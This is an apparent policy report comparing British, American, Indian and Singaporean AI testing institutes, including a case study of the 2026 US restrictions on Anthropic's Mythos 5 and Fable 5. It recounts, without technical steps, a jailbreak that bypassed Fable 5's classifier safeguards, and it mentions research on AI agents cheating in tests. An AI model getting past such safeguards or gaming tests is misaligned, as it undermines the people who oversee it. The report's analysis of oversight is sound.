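Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute a direct link to Downing Street. She stepped back from both full-time roles at the end of September, for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Combining the jobs made briefings quick, but it also meant that both posts had to be filled when she left them.

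The institute has no legal power over developers. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A member of the House of Lords has since urged ministers to let the institute delay or prevent dangerous launches, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the institute had a legal right to see every frontier model, it would no longer depend on developers' goodwill. A veto is harder to justify, because companies would contest every test in court, and the same office would both produce the evidence and judge it. Parliament could give the institute the right of access and leave the veto to a minister.

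The American centre also exists only by executive action. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither federal officials nor frontier companies have any legal duty to listen to it. In June 2026, a House committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Supporters of a move point out that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote growth, and that this aim may conflict with a safety finding.

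The centre's mandate contains a similar tension. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government and tasks it with evaluating industry's models. The centre must also guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. It can do all of this honestly, but another government reading its reports might reasonably wonder which task took priority.

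India has spread its specialists across universities and other partners, whose work is coordinated by the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the electronics ministry announced in January 2025. The partners' early projects included methods for making models forget data, reducing bias and explaining models' decisions. This research is useful, but it doesn't test a frontier developer's claims. The government's governance guidelines of November 2025 give the institute a technical advisory role, alongside a group of ministries and an expert committee. This design costs little and uses the country's engineering colleges, but professors with grants and full teaching loads can't test a new model at short notice.

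In 2024 Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute. The institute's best-known work is with its counterparts in other countries. In a joint exercise published in 2025, teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. American developers have less reason to look for this weakness, so a small country can contribute by testing what the larger institutes neglect. However, the exercise didn't include the most capable models of the time, and the institute has no power to demand access to such models.

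| | United Kingdom | United States | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Electronics ministry and partner universities | Nanyang Technological University |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Perhaps 30 to 40 | No comparable public count | No comparable public count |
| Funding | £66 million a year | $10–15 million a year | A share of about $2.3 million over five years | A share of S$50 million, announced in 2022 |
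| Pay | Up to £145,000 below senior leaders | About $195,000 at the top of the standard scale | University and project rates | University rates |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None | None |

The American staff figure is an estimate based on Transformer's report that the British institute has more than three times as many people. The Indian sum is what the government originally set aside for all work on safe and trusted AI under its national AI programme, so the institute's share may be smaller. Singapore's S$50 million was for research on digital trust in general.

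The British institute publishes the most about frontier models. It has published test results and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and has released its testing software, Inspect, for free. The American centre has published draft guidance on running evaluations, research on how AI agents cheat in tests, and assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but stopped releasing its assessment reports in June 2026. India's and Singapore's institutes have published little that would help an official judge a particular frontier model.

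### Why reports of the budget gap differ

The British institute's annual budget is about eight times the American centre's according to ABC News, and almost six times according to Transformer. Both estimates are defensible because the two outlets count different American funding.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026. According to IFP, the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology, spread over 2025 and 2026. Counting half the loan brings the year's total to $15 million. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound.

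| American funding counted | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress only, 2026 | $10 million | 8.8 |
| With half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |
| IFP's estimate of what the centre needs | $84 million | 1.0 |

The better figure for what the centre could spend in 2026 is $15 million, but it can count on only $10 million because the two-year loan ended on 30 September. The June bill would allow up to $20 million. Another draft would authorise $100 million, though Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate vote.

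IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That looks too high. Britain's government spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year and the American federal government roughly $7 trillion, so the matching sum would be about $350 million. The American centre gets less than a twentieth of even this lower amount.

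The gap will probably grow soon. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for the British institute. If the government spends it over three years, the annual budget will rise to £106 million, or about 14 times what Congress gave the centre. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which its budget doesn't fully reflect.

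The centre's budget mostly limits how many people it can employ. IFP assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing, and $84 million would pay for about 190 after setting aside a fifth for computing and contracts. Top salaries in the two countries hardly differ, since £145,000 is about $193,000.

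### How Britain hired specialists quickly

British departments must normally fill posts on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute hired faster while keeping to that principle. In 2024 the institute told the commission, which regulates recruitment, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job within a week of applying.

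The law allows the commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The department argued for an exemption on the grounds that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that didn't exist elsewhere in government. The institute put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews to reduce the risk of favouritism or poor choices.

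The commission then piloted a new approach called Class Approvals. It approved a type of role and a selection method in advance, and the institute could hire a small number of people who met those conditions. The institute reported how it had used the approvals, and the commission checked that it had kept to the terms. As confidence grew, the commission expanded the pilot and let the department make more exceptions. The commission has since offered the approach to other organisations.

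Under a Class Approval, the commission scrutinises the hiring process rather than each appointment. This is sensible when the process is good, because a regulator with no machine learning experts can't judge whether a candidate understands neural networks, but it can check that qualified people interviewed her. Its weakness is public transparency. The commission publishes exceptions only from Pay Band 2 upwards, roughly director level, so most researchers hired this way will not appear on the list. It also doesn't report how many people the institute hired, how long hiring took or how many stayed. The pilot is promising, but it is hard to assess without these figures.

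Faster hiring didn't remove the other obstacles. Wallich, the former adviser who helped create the institute's course for civil servants, told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate technical staff. Normal departments promote people for managing larger teams, which doesn't suit specialists whose main skill is finding ways to make models fail. He also says that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can miss unusual talent. Removing names protects candidates from prejudice, but it can also keep recruiters from seeing published research that shows who is best for the job. Security clearance is still slow, and testers without it can't discuss classified threats with the agencies that most need their results.

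The exceptions also last only for a fixed period. Many staff have given up far higher pay for what some call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, which removed a conflict of interest at great personal cost. Few people will make such a sacrifice for a whole career, so the institute has a rotation problem too. It will keep what it learns only if departing staff leave tests and records that others can use.

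Britain can recruit testers from abroad, and the head of the team that broke into ChatGPT is a 25-year-old American. The United States requires its own testers to be citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. None of CAISI's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, so a faster recruitment process would not have helped it then.

### Does more expertise make regulators better?

No one has measured whether testing institutes improve decisions about AI, because the institutes are too new and governments have made too few such decisions. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, where researchers could study the effects of a regulator losing staff or time.

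In a 2021 paper, Kandrac and Schlusche studied how a loss of supervision affected American savings banks. In 1983 the federal supervisor for five southern states moved its office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it. Savings banks in the region suddenly had far less supervision, for a reason unrelated to their conduct. Kandrac and Schlusche compared them, before and after the move, with savings banks in other regions. The less supervised banks grew faster, took more risks, especially in property, and were more likely to fail.

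The study's design is strong because the supervisors left before the banks got into trouble. Governments usually send more supervisors to banks that are already in trouble, which makes supervision look useless or even harmful. However, Texas also had an oil and property boom followed by a crash, and comparing it with other regions may not remove all of that effect.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied how time affects examiners' work by following individuals at the American patent office through a series of promotions. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for an application, typically by 10 to 15%, and an examiner at the top of the scale has about half the time of a new one for the same kind of case. As their time shrank, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality.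 Promotion also brings experience and more independence, either of which could lead an examiner to grant more patents. Frakes and Wasserman separated these effects from the effect of time partly by looking for changes around each promotion, since experience builds up gradually.

This finding applies fairly well to AI testing. A tester who has only three days before a launch, like an examiner given half the hours, will look in fewer places and find fewer faults. It is also hard to tell that faults were missed, because a hurried test and a thorough one can both end with a report of "no serious problems found". An institute negotiating with a company may gain more from a few extra weeks with the model than from a few extra staff.

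The comparison is limited because bank supervisors and patent examiners can act on what they find, by restricting a bank or rejecting an application, while none of the four institutes can stop a release. Some of the benefit of extra staff would therefore depend on companies or ministers responding. Both studies also concern losses, and a supervisor's poor performance after losing three-quarters of its staff doesn't show that one with a hundred specialists would do much better with two hundred. Savings banks had also failed before, so bank examiners knew what to look for, while AI testers are still inventing their methods.

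Even so, the evidence supports the modest conclusion that regulators miss things when they lose expertise or time, and that the companies they oversee take advantage. This is a better argument for preventing further staff departures at the American centre than for doubling the size of the British institute.

### What generalists still need to know

With a good institute, officials don't need to learn to run tests themselves, but they still need to know enough about AI to commission the right tests, notice what a finding leaves out and turn it into advice.

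The November letter shows what this involves. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. An official should be able to work out that task length grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times if it doubles every five. She should then ask how often the models succeeded at these tasks, whether anyone was defending the networks they attacked, and how many models the new trend is based on. The warning may well still hold, but she will know from the answers whether to plan for attacks on neglected systems or on well-guarded ones.

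Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Woollacott specifies that these were attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. Part of the rise could come from better reporting, because a large attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had just been in the news, and organisations that look for AI in an attack are more likely to find and report it.

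Officials who rely on specialists also need to know what has shaped the specialists' views. Several leaders of the British institute used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That experience gave them knowledge that civil servants generally lack, but it may also have given them shared assumptions about which risks matter. An official can ask whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion and, on important questions, get a second opinion from a university.

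A single institute can also become a bottleneck. In September 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. The chair's letter, published by the UK Parliament, concerns an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The delay is understandable, because briefing politicians takes time away from testing models. If generalists could answer the simpler questions, the specialists would have more time for the hard ones.

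The two kinds of official are most useful together on questions such as how long to delay a release. The AI Security Institute has found that leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose a company offers to hold back a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The specialists can tell a minister that attackers may be able to download a similar model for free in about half a year. They can't say whether hospitals and banks could repair their systems in that time, or what it would cost to make them do so. An official who has worked in health or finance knows whom to ask, but she also needs to understand that the estimate covers only cyber abilities and that the gap has been narrowing.

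## Four governments' responses to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

In June 2026 the American government had to make such a decision at short notice. Three days after Anthropic released two models that are very good at finding security flaws, the government restricted them. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. CAISI, the American testing institute, seems to have tested one or both models beforehand. Officials, journalists and Anthropic have left an unusually full record, which helps to show whether what the testers knew reached the people who decided.

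Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who use it to defend software. Anyone could use Fable 5. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. The fear was that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past such safeguards, would give the public the abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5.

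The evidence is much better for some steps in the American case than for others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce Department replaces CAISI's new director | Department confirms the change; unnamed sources give the motive |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Official text |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed sources |
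| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models | Letter seen by reporters; Anthropic's statement |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for over 100 US institutions | Letter quoted by reporters; spokesman on record |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions | Commerce secretary's public post; Anthropic's statement |
| October–November | CAISI officials begin to answer to the White House | Unnamed current and former officials |

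### A new director and a new order

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing onboarding. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post also reported that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked.

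Burns would have been testing the models of a company he had just left, which was a reasonable argument for choosing someone else. But the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

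Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the main role in judging frontier models. They are in charge of designing the tests and the voluntary framework for early access. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

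The NSA is clearly suited to the work, since it knows how foreign intelligence services attack networks and can handle secrets that most CAISI testers can't share with companies. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join.

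A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause.

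The pause could be justified on security grounds, because a report on which models are best at hacking also helps people looking for a hacking tool. But members of both parties objected to it. In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, noting that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

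The halt doesn't seem to have been total. NIST's website later listed an item on a Chinese model released in August, a joint exercise with the British institute and draft guidance. But CAISI has not published an assessment of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so outsiders can't check what it told the government about them.

### The restrictions of 12 June

The crisis began when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

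The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter on Friday 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the letter's arrival at 5:21 pm. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

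The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that it wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic responded that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

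Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Only one set of safeguards kept millions of users from the model's exceptional hacking ability, and somebody had bypassed it within days. If a hostile intelligence service used the model to find flaws in American networks, it would keep that knowledge, whereas users who lost access could get it back. A short pause might therefore have been sensible even if the jailbreak later proved minor.

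Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was already known to be minor. It had asked weaker models to do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one piece of attack code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They had a point about defence, since the shutdown also took the models away from people using them to repair software.

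Administration officials told Fox Business that the Fable 5 jailbreak opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Both are interested parties, but Anthropic's account is easier to check because it names the models that matched Fable 5. An official with good technical judgement would have asked on the Friday evening what the jailbroken model could do that an ordinary one couldn't. CAISI could probably have answered within hours by giving the same code to a few other models.

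The administration also seems to have had two worries that required different evidence. A jailbreak mattered for Fable 5, which the public could use. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so the main danger was that a partner would pass on access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. The official who spoke to Axios said the jailbreak affected Mythos, while Anthropic and Reddie say it affected Fable 5. The official may have been using shorthand, since the models are so closely related, but a careful briefing would have separated the two risks.

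### Who decided, and what CAISI contributed

Lutnick signed the letter, but several accounts, mostly from unnamed sources, describe a wider struggle among officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, although he didn't oversee AI testing. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross hadn't acted urgently enough.

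Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded, including Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the models' abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI safety and may be sympathetic to the testers. Even so, the order of events supports its conclusion, since Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday, three days after the letter.

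A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. If so, one part of the government cleared a model that another withdrew three days later. "Approved" may be too strong, since the testers may only have raised no objection.

The executive order couldn't settle the matter either. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business, but the agencies had until 1 August to decide which models it covered. Lutnick wrote his letter only ten days into their 60-day period. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so he may not have broken the order.

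It isn't clear that the 2018 law applies. Reddie explains that export controls are based on something crossing a border, whereas the models stayed on servers and customers reached them over the internet. The government would answer that showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. Nobody has tested in court whether letting a foreigner use a chatbot counts as showing them the technology.

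### What Anthropic promised

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in daily talks. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In his public post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

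According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

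Anthropic's list is more detailed. The company will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend technical staff to help evaluators, and supply computing power for government tests. These offers would help a small institute a great deal, but they would also make it more dependent on the company it tests.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has reported. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

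According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its testers had reason to doubt that the restrictions were necessary. If it meant only the new ones, the pressure may have led to a real improvement. A published CAISI report would clarify which it meant, but because of the halt in June, the only public account of its view comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

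Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. A generalist who can't program could ask all four questions. The government should still write its own version, because companies that set the scale can influence which incidents count as serious.

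### CAISI moves closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI became CAISSI. Two weeks later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy. A White House official said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions were made, citing coordination problems with Commerce.

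The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described only an informal reporting line. ABC News reported critics' fears for the centre's independence and quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy that serves the public. Days after the June restrictions, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued that the administration was too open to outside interests to be trusted with AI oversight.

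The events of June also support the opposite view, that closeness to the White House brings influence. CAISI was at a distance from the White House, and its tests seem to have had little influence even though the secretary of its own department signed the letter. Officials who work near Cairncross are more likely to be included in the next decision. Closeness could also bring money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios has supported more resources for the centre.

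But Cairncross is also one of the officials said to have stopped CAISI's reports. The move could give the testers more influence in private while making it harder for the public to tell whether anyone changed their findings. An informal reporting line makes this worse because it may leave no record of who asked for what. The government could get most of the benefit by having a CAISI official brief the White House while NIST kept control of the written findings.

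The Federation of American Scientists proposes another check, this one on the NSA. Independent research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards for frontier models. The centres don't depend on developers for funding. Their review would take extra time, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

### Britain had testers but no decision to make

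Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Transformer reports that Anthropic's system card for the two models lists several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI, and that the same is true of OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6. This is good evidence that the British findings reached the developers, but weaker evidence that CAISI found less, because the American centre shares its results with companies in confidence and may not have wanted them published.

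Jade Leung still worked both at the institute and as the prime minister's adviser, so the findings, including any concern about Fable 5, could also have reached Downing Street without passing through several layers of generalists. Transformer reports that the institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The public record doesn't show what advice reached the prime minister this way or whether it changed what the prime minister did.

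British ministers also had a much easier task, because the US government made the choice between withdrawing a popular product and leaving a possible security hole open. Lutnick's letter applied to all foreign nationals, so even British testers who had worked on the safeguards would have needed a licence to continue. Their expertise helped Britain understand the models better, but it didn't give Britain any control over who could use them.

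### India and Singapore depended on Washington's decision

Users worldwide, including those in India and Singapore, lost both models on 12 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to American institutions, and at the end of June Anthropic was still discussing with the US government how to extend access to partners abroad. Semafor describes frustration among European officials and other American allies at their dependence on Washington, but doesn't cover whether Indian or Singaporean agencies sought access or gave instructions to their banks.

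Officials in Delhi and Singapore had to decide how to protect their own networks, not whether to release the models. Advice on this would naturally start with India's computer emergency response team and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The two countries' testers had only three days with Fable 5 before it became unavailable, which was too short for a thorough test. But they didn't need Fable 5 to check Anthropic's main claim. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same flaws, came from a Chinese developer outside Lutnick's control, so either country's institute could have repeated that part of the comparison if it had a copy of Amazon's report.

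Such a test would have been useful whichever side was right. If widely available models could already find the flaws, banks needed to fix them at once, and taking Fable 5 offline would have done little to protect the banks. An instruction to banks that cited such a test, rather than only repeating Anthropic's assurances or Washington's warning, would be a sign that technical knowledge had reached the people in charge.

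### Why the testers may have had so little influence

The American case shows that a government can employ able testers and still make a major decision largely without them. It doesn't show why this happened, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Senior officials may not have known what CAISI could tell them. A short course could help with that, and so could a rule that nobody restricts a model before hearing from the people who have tested it. Or officials may have heard from CAISI but misunderstood the answer, for example by treating a narrow jailbreak as proof that every safeguard had failed. In that case, practice with real system cards would help more. A third possibility is that they understood the answer but decided that the security risk, or the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, mattered more, and training would not have changed that decision.

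No one knows whether the 18 days prevented an attack, and the models' safe return doesn't prove that the original fear was foolish. Britain's response isn't a fair comparison, because its ministers faced a different decision. To learn more from the next case, the government would need to record what it asked the testers, what they answered and what the decision-makers believed before and after. It could keep that record secret at first and publish it once companies had fixed the flaws.

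## What trials show about training officials

Most organisations judge a course by asking participants whether they liked it. In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor who studied workplace training, proposed four levels for evaluating courses, and trainers still use them.

| Level | What it measures | Example from the oversight of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether participants liked the course and think they learned something | Officials rate a class on system cards 4.6 out of 5 |
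| Knowledge | Whether they can answer questions they couldn't answer before | They can explain why a low test score may not mean that a model lacks an ability |
| Behaviour at work | Whether they do their jobs differently | They ask a developer how long its testers spent trying to break a safeguard |
| Results | Whether the public is better off | The government delays a dangerous model and lets a harmless one through |

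Trainers can measure satisfaction as soon as a course ends. Results may take years to appear and depend on much besides the course, so few evaluations measure them. Success on one level doesn't guarantee success on the next. For example, an official may learn that a test of a model was too short to show much, but say nothing because her minister has already promised to welcome the model.

### How governments evaluate their AI courses

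Governments mostly publish registrations and completions, which don't reach even the first level. The satisfaction score for the US General Services Administration's 2024 series does. The saved hours that Singapore's minister cited are evidence about an AI tool, not a course.

Britain's One Big Thing is particularly hard to evaluate. The whole civil service learns about the same subject in the same months, so the only people to compare with are those who skipped it, and they probably differ in other ways. Even if surveys before and after the campaign showed that officials had become more at ease with AI, that might have happened anyway in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

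InnovateUS, an American programme that trains public servants, published the first report from its research observatory in October 2026. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* summarises the report. Participants' confidence rose after training, but the programme doesn't yet know whether the courses change everyday work or improve services. It has trained more than 250,000 people, though this total includes people who took courses in data analysis and human-centred design. About 90,000 of them work in Washington DC, Indiana and Ohio, whose governments have little to do with testing frontier models.

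Reboot Democracy also cites a pilot in which Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT responsibly. They reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. This is closer to evidence about behaviour at work, but the employees estimated the savings themselves. People do this badly, as the evaluators who taught Imperial's fellows warned. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having ChatGPT.

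In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker with no AI training used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. The worker pasted in confidential details about a family and didn't notice that the chatbot had played down signs of danger. A good course would warn against both mistakes, but one case can't show how often a course would prevent them.

### Why confidence is weak evidence of judgement

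Confidence has some value in oversight because an official who doubts her understanding may accept an evasive answer. But a 2010 review by Sitzmann and colleagues found that trainees' ratings of their own knowledge were only moderately related to what they had learned, and more closely related to how motivated and satisfied they felt.

Suppose an official assesses developers' safety claims before and after a course. Before it, she is 60% sure of each verdict and right 60% of the time. Afterwards, she is 80% sure and right 65% of the time. Her confidence, which a survey would measure, has risen four times as much as her accuracy, which would take a test to measure. Because she now feels fairly certain but is still wrong 35% of the time, she may stop asking for second opinions that she needs.

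A good course might even lower officials' confidence. An official who learns how easily testers can underestimate a model should trust a reassuring score less than before, and a survey of confidence would record this as a failure.

### Econometrics for new officials in Pakistan

The most relevant trial of whether a course can change how officials use evidence took place in Pakistan. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) tested a course in econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to work out what causes what. The course focused on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, and on why a simple correlation can mislead.

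About 200 officials at a national training academy took part. They had just entered the service after passing an exam that admits about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year, so they resemble new Indian Administrative Service officers or British Fast Streamers more than the people who now advise ministers on AI. But the researchers call them "deputy ministers", and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as "definitely not at the beginning of their careers".

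In October 2020 each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, and *Mindsight*, by Daniel Siegel. The first is an introductory undergraduate econometrics book about cause and effect. The second is a self-help book and served as the comparison. A lottery then decided which book each official got. Those who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose *Mindsight* had a 15% chance of getting *Mastering 'Metrics* instead. Because these odds depended on the official's choice, the researchers accounted for that choice when they compared the two groups.

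Both groups wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and another 1,500 words on how they would apply it in their jobs. The best essay writers won vouchers worth $80 to $150. The following March, both groups watched and discussed a lecture by one of their book's authors. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements. Since both groups did the same amount of work for the same rewards, the differences between them probably came from what the books taught.

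| Outcome | Difference the econometrics course made |
|---|---|
| Rating of quantitative analysis, out of 5 | Up 0.9 points before the lecture and 1.5 just after it; comparison group averaged 2.7 |
| Research methods exam | Up 0.8 standard deviations |
| Public policy exam | Up 0.5 standard deviations |
| Teamwork assessment | No clear change |
| Public money they would pay for a randomised trial | Up 300% |
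| Public money they would pay for correlational data | Down by about a third |
| Public money they would pay for a senior official's advice | No clear change |

The exam results are the best evidence that the officials learned something. The academy set the exams for its own purposes, about six months after the course began. A gain of 0.8 standard deviations would move an average official to about the 79th percentile.

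The amounts officials would spend indicate how much they valued different kinds of evidence. Trained officials would spend roughly $5,000 to $8,500 more of public funds on the results of a randomised trial, and about 1% of a month's salary more of their own money. They valued correlational data less, so the course didn't simply make them want more data of every kind.

Mehmood and colleagues then tested a policy choice that similar officials faced at the time. Participants had to choose between giving deworming medicine to children in a small town and putting computer labs in its schools. The researchers recommended the labs, so anyone who only wanted to please them would have chosen those. Participants then read a short summary of a study that found deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% twenty years later.

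Before they read it, officials in both groups thought the effect was about 5% on average. Trained officials moved their estimates towards 13%, and the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came only from people whose first estimate was below 13%. Most of the comparison group barely changed their estimates, and a few moved them in the wrong direction.

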